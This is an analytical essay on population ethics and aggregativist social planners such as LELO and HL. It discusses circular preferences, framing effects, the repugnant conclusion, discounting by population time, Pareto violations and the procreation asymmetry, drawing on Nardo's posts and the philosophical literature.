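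Even if Centaur predicted laboratory choices perfectly, it would be far from the model LELO needs. Those choices usually take seconds and involve small sums of money. Nobody has ever chosen between two sequences of billions of lives, so there is no data for training a model on such choices or checking its predictions.

Centaur also produces probabilities, while Π has to return a set of options. Somebody would have to pick a cutoff below which an option counts as one that no human would choose. A language model gives almost every option some probability, however small, so if the cutoff were zero, the first guarantee would rule out almost nothing.

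### Irrational humans make irrational planners

According to Nardo, the most serious objection to aggregativism is that a planner who copies human choices will copy human mistakes. The clearest case is circular preferences, which can arise when a person compares lives by their length, comfort and companionship, and prefers whichever life is better in two of the three respects.

| Life | Length | Comfort | Companionship |
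|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Worst | Best | Middle |
| C | Middle | Worst | Best |

This person prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Now let a planner following HL choose among three policies that would give everybody life A, everybody life B or everybody life C. A lottery in which every ticket is life A is simply life A, so the planner has the same circular preferences and is open to a *money pump*:

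1. The planner starts with policy A and pays £1 million to switch to B.
2. The planner pays another £1 million to switch from B to C.
3. The planner pays a third £1 million to switch from C back to A.

Society is back where it started and £3 million poorer, and the planner would make the same trades again. This can't happen to a utilitarian planner, who would refuse the third trade because if u ranks B above A and C above B, it also ranks C above A.

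Nardo lists other defects that a planner could inherit, including sensitivity to how someone describes the options. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain one. When the researchers said instead that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22 per cent chose it. A planner who copied these people might change a health policy because someone had reworded the briefing.

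Nardo expects aggregativism to perform adequately anyway, because most people get by without anyone exploiting them badly. But a government or a powerful machine would be a far more tempting target than most people are. A person might also notice the trick after one round, while a machine could make the same three trades thousands of times before anyone noticed.

### How far to idealise

One remedy is to model a better human, with more information, fewer biases and no circular preferences. The formula allows this, since Π can be any function of the right type. Nardo is wary of this remedy, partly because of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay "On the limits of idealized values".

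Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would want. You could idealise a person by giving them all the relevant facts, a thousand years to think, or much greater intelligence, and each method might leave them with different values. It is hard to see what would make one method correct, apart from your own judgement about which to trust. Carlsmith imagines a vastly enhanced "galaxy Joe" whose wishes might seem alien to the present Joe, and asks why the present Joe should defer to him.

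Nardo sees a trade-off, with a typical human at one extreme and argmax at the other. Moving towards argmax removes mistakes, but it makes the imagined chooser more alien and gives us less reason to treat its choices as a guide to morality. Nardo prefers to stay near the human end and accept the mistakes.

Staying there also protects the two guarantees. If the idealised human maximises a personal utility function, Nardo's construction against utilitarianism also works against aggregativism. This human will choose any option that comes with a wonderful life when all the others come with a miserable one, so no possible option is off limits in every context. Nardo's safeguard depends on people having scruples and habits that they keep even when dropping them would lead to a better outcome, and some ways of making people more rational would remove these.

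A planner could idealise selectively, removing the circular preferences and keeping the refusal to torture, but someone would have to decide which human quirks are mistakes and which are values. People disagree about this even in ordinary cases. Nardo would have the planner copy people's discounting of the future, for example, whereas Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

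## What does living every life in turn imply about population size, suffering and birth order?

Total utilitarianism implies that however many excellent lives there are, some number of lives barely worth living would be better. Jacob Nebel, in *Totalism without Repugnance*, follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in calling this the repugnant conclusion. Nebel's example compares ten billion flourishing people with a much larger number of oysters or newborn infants whose short lives contain only mild pleasures.

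HL and average utilitarianism avoid the conclusion because they give no weight to the number of people. Under LELO, the number matters, but the planner compares one enormously long life with another. Nardo expects most people to give up some quality for extra time, but not nearly all of it, which would make LELO a compromise between total and average utilitarianism. The formal definitions in the first companion post hold the population fixed, but they extend easily to populations of different sizes because a list of lives can have any length.

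Roger Crisp, the philosopher who traced LELO to Lewis, has a thought experiment about the same choice. A soul waiting to be born can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the mildly pleasant life of an oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes. Many people would choose Haydn's life no matter how long the oyster's lasted.

### How people judge long and short lives

Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, asked people to rate how desirable a life was from a short description. In one version, a woman is extremely happy until she dies suddenly. In another, she has a few more years that are pleasant but less happy than the rest. The length of the life made little difference to the ratings, and people preferred the version without the extra years. The researchers called this the James Dean effect. People thought a terrible life, by contrast,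 was better with some moderately bad years added at the end, which the researchers named the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect.

If Π worked like these ratings, LELO would avoid the repugnant conclusion but have two serious drawbacks. After a wonderful history, the planner would refuse to add people whose lives were merely pleasant, even if adding them made nobody else worse off. After a terrible history, the planner would want to add people with moderately bad lives because they would improve the ending. Average utilitarianism has both drawbacks too.

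But rating a stranger's biography is different from choosing your own future. In *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, Rozin and Stellar (2009) had 68 students rate the life of a man who discovers a drug. They gave it an average of 86 out of 100 when the story ended with his death, and 58 when another sentence or two revealed that the drug had caused birth defects. The students seem to have judged his life partly as a story, since they even thought it contained less happiness in the second version, although he never learned about the defects.

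Health economists study a choice closer to the one in LELO when they ask how many years of life a person would give up for better health. According to *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?*, five research groups found that people who highly valued prolonging life gave up fewer years. In one study, those who wanted to stay alive "at all costs" were reluctant to give up any. If Π modelled someone like that, LELO would imply the repugnant conclusion, so Nardo's compromise depends on whose choices Π describes.

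### What discounting does to later lives

Nardo's formal argument relies on people discounting the future. If life p lasts T years and life q follows it, then at a yearly discount rate of r,

v(p ▹ q) = v(p) + (1 + r)⁻ᵀ v(q)

Nardo gives no figures, so suppose that r is 2 per cent a year and every life lasts 80 years. Each life then multiplies the value of everything after it by a discount factor of 1.02⁻⁸⁰, or about 0.205.

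Lives worth 1 now add up to 1 + 0.205 + 0.042 + …, which stays below 1.26 however many there are. One life worth 100 is therefore better than any number of them, so the repugnant conclusion doesn't follow. However, lives worth 100 can never add up to 126, because the second adds only 20.5 and the third about 4. The planner would rather have one person with a life worth 126 than a billion people with lives worth 100, which seems at least as hard to accept as the repugnant conclusion.

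A much smaller discount rate would give a more sensible compromise. At about one ten-billionth of one per cent a year, the last of eight billion lives would still count half as much as the first, and lives worth 1 each could never total more than about 11.5 billion, however many there were. Eight billion excellent lives would then be better than any number of lives barely worth living. But Nardo wants Π to describe how people actually choose, and nobody has shown that people discount at anything like this rate.

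### Torture for the sake of small benefits

Suppose everyone in a population is comfortable, and the planner can make all but one of them very slightly better off, but the remaining person would then suffer a lifetime of agony. If the population is large enough, total and average utilitarianism both require the planner to do this. Nardo finds that conclusion unacceptable and thinks aggregativism can avoid it.

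Under HL, the planner's chance of being the victim in a population of n people is one in n. Nardo suggests that a human might refuse the gamble however large n is, because people can't represent probabilities precisely and may treat every risk below some level as equal to that level. Such a refusal would violate the continuity axiom, but Nardo is describing how people actually choose.

This answer has two problems. First, people often ignore tiny risks instead of exaggerating them. For example, they drive across town to a slightly better restaurant despite some risk of burning to death in a crash. Second, suppose a person did treat every risk below one in a million as exactly one in a million. In a population of ten billion, they would treat the risk of being someone who suffers the same whether one person suffered or a thousand did, so HL would give the planner no reason to save the other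 999.

A utilitarian might also question the intuition that small benefits can never add up to something important. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) describes an argument by Parfit about a community of just over a million people. For each member in turn, we can give either that person an extra year of life or everyone an extra minute. Everyone gains one year if we always choose the year, but about two years if we always choose the minute. This shows that tiny benefits must count for something, but it falls far short of showing that they could justify torture.

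Nardo thinks LELO is even less tolerant of extreme suffering than HL, because the planner is certain to go through the agony and so can't dismiss it as unlikely. Brian Tomasik (2013) makes a similar appeal to self-interest in *Three Types of Negative Utilitarianism*. He says he would not accept a day in hell, which he imagines as drowning in lava while still able to feel pain, for any number of days in heaven.

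Tomasik also sees the difficulty with this. Ten days at 999°C seem worse than one day at 1,000°C, a hundred days at 998°C seem worse still, and so on down to 50°C. An immense number of days in uncomfortable heat would then be worse than the day at 1,000°C. So if enough happiness can make up for mild discomfort, it can also make up for that day. Tomasik doesn't know which of these intuitions to reject.

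Discounting causes a more immediate problem for Nardo, whose example puts the tortured life first. If that life instead came tenth and was worth minus 1,000,000, discounting at 2 per cent a year over the nine earlier lives would reduce the loss to about 0.64. A gain of 1 for each of those nine people would total nearly 1.26 after discounting. LELO would therefore recommend the torture, even if only the first person gained anything.

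The best reply is that real people wouldn't discount certain torture in this way. Economists assume a constant rate for convenience, and Π can treat agony differently from ordinary pleasures. Losing your memory first might not help much either. Bernard Williams observed in 1970 that if you expected to be tortured tomorrow, you would hardly be comforted to learn that your memories would be erased first.

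This reply is plausible, but it needs a human who discounts later happiness steeply and later agony hardly at all. It also matters for population size, because any long human future will almost certainly include some people who suffer terribly. If no amount of happiness could make up for even one such life, a planner following LELO should prefer that humanity had no future. To avoid this conclusion, Nardo needs a human who would refuse to be tortured in return for trivial benefits but would accept some torture in return for billions of good lives.

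### Worse for both people

A commenter on Nardo's final post showed that LELO with discounting can recommend an option that is worse for everybody. By default, Amy is born first with a life worth 98, and Bobby second with a life worth 100. The planner can reverse the birth order, but this makes each life worse by 1.

| Option | First life | Second life | Total at 2 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
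| Leave the order alone | Amy, 98 | Bobby, 100 | 118.5 |
| Reverse the order | Bobby, 99 | Amy, 97 | 118.9 |

If d is the discount factor per life, reversing the order is better when 99 + 97d is greater than 98 + 100d, so when d is below one third. With 80-year lives, that means a discount rate above about 1.4 per cent a year. At such rates, the planner harms both people to have the better life sooner.

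This example led Nardo to accept that aggregativism can violate the Pareto principle. Nardo could imagine personally taking such an offer, but thought nobody would be imprudent enough to accept extreme suffering just to reorder their experiences. Nardo also proposed three repairs, each of which makes the imagined human more alien than the one before: modelling someone who is unusually good at delaying gratification, training the model to be more patient if it is a neural network, or idealising it until order no longer matters.

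Making the planner more patient reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With d at 0.9, the planner would still reverse the order even if this left Amy and Bobby each 0.1 worse off. Making order irrelevant would stop the planner from harming people just to rearrange them, but it would also remove the discounting of later lives, which Nardo's formal answer to the repugnant conclusion depends on.

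It would not be enough either to keep Amy first whatever the planner does, because the length of her life also matters. Suppose the planner can extend it from 80 years to 90, raising its value from 98 to 99, without changing Bobby's life. Bobby's life now starts ten years later in the sequence, so at a 2 per cent discount rate its contribution falls from 20.5 to 16.8. Under LELO, the planner should therefore not extend Amy's life, even though she would benefit and Bobby would be no worse off.

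### Why the lives go in order of birth

Alexandrie, who had questioned the contrast between LELO and utilitarianism, doubted that the lives could be put in any non-arbitrary order. Nardo replied that ordering them by date of birth seems reasonable because it fits people's preferences about the order of events, such as the wish for things to improve, and prevents the distant past from affecting what we should do now.

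A commenter on the second companion post raised a well-known objection to average utilitarianism, which is that it seems absurd for the choice to have a child to depend on how happy people were in the distant past. If the ancient Egyptians were very happy, having a child today may be wrong because it lowers the average, but if they were miserable, having the same child may be right because it raises the average.

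Nardo agreed that this was counterintuitive but had some sympathy for the average view. Suppose Alice can create either one person with a life worth 10 or two people with lives worth 9 each. If Alice's own creator faced the same choice, and her decision is evidence of theirs, she has a reason to prefer the single better life, because she would want her creator to have chosen it. The commenter answered that the average view doesn't reliably favour that option. If ten people with lives worth 1 already exist, creating the one person raises the average to 1.8, while creating the two raises it to 2.3.

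With birth order and a constant discount rate, the number of Egyptians can't change which future is best. Everyone who has already died comes before everyone not yet born, so the past reduces the value of every possible future by the same proportion. Other orders lack this advantage. For example, the traveller could live the worst lives first, which would give the most weight to the people who suffer most. Economists call this kind of rule rank-discounted utilitarianism. But each miserable Egyptian would then come before happier future people, so the number of miserable Egyptians could affect our choices.

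Even if lives are lived in birth order, a planner whose tastes depend on what came before would need to know about earlier lives. For example, a planner who values variety would need to know what life was like in ancient Egypt before deciding what kind of life to add next.

Living the lives in birth order also changes how discounting works. Governments that discount future benefits usually do so by calendar time, but LELO discounts by *population time*, the total number of years people have lived up to that point. Nardo heard of the idea in a talk by the philosopher Hilary Greaves and thinks it makes much more sense than calendar discounting. If humanity survived for 1,000 years only as frozen embryos, calendar discounting at 2 per cent a year would make the people born afterwards count about 400 million times less. LELO would not discount them for those years, because nobody would have lived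 through them.

In a crowded world, however, population time passes quickly, because eight billion people live through eight billion years of it in one calendar year. At a 2 per cent discount rate, each person alive today would count for at most about a fifth as much as the next older person, and nearly all the weight would fall on the few oldest people in the world. In the first companion post, Nardo warns of a "tyranny of the earlier", which would be almost complete at ordinary discount rates.

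### Creating happy and unhappy people

Many people believe that creating a miserable life makes the world worse, but that creating a happy one doesn't make it better. Rhys Southan, summarising a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, calls this "the Asymmetry", also known as the procreation asymmetry. Total utilitarianism conflicts with the Asymmetry because it counts an extra happy life as a gain.

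When a commenter asked whether aggregativism had the same problem, Nardo answered that it depends on ζ and Π. Under LELO, creating a happy person adds a happy life to the traveller's future. Most people would give up something for that, but would probably give up more to avoid an equally miserable life. Nardo guessed that the balance might be around 30 to 70, compared with 50 to 50 on a symmetrical view and 0 to 100 on the full asymmetry. He stressed that this was an empirical question.

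At 30 to 70, creating one happy person and one equally miserable person would make things worse overall, but creating enough happy people would make up for the miserable one. Anyone who accepts the full asymmetry will find this inadequate. They usually argue that a person who never exists misses nothing. That argument does not apply under LELO, because the traveller exists whatever happens and loses a happy life whenever the planner decides not to create one.

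### Many people treated as one

Rawls objected that utilitarianism applies one person's way of making choices to a whole society, "conflating all persons into one". LELO does this openly. In the society of three described earlier, Ada's comfortable 80 years can make up for Chloe's 40 years of poverty for the traveller, who lives both lives, but not for Chloe, who lives only her own.

Chappell and Meissner reply that many arguments for utilitarianism don't begin by treating society as one person, so Rawls's complaint may defeat only one way of arguing for the view. This doesn't help Nardo, whose argument does begin that way, but two of their other replies are more useful. They argue that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor accepts that we may sometimes burden one person for another's benefit. They also cite the philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued that equal concern for everyone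 means treating other people's interests as a prudent person treats their own. On Hare's view, LELO is a way of working out what equal concern requires, and a planner can use it without believing that Ada and Chloe are the same person.

In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell goes further, arguing that adding up welfare is the best way to respect separate persons. An ideally good person would have a separate desire for each individual to flourish, and so would care more when more people suffered. Someone who cared only about the worst-off person would stop caring about a victim after finding another who was worse off. Chappell adds that if the first person's presence makes saving the second any less important, we have failed to value the two independently.

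This defence works if LELO adds lives up without discounting, but LELO then leads to the same choices as total utilitarianism, and to the repugnant conclusion. With discounting at 2 per cent, the second person's life counts only a fifth as much as the first person's, solely because it comes later.
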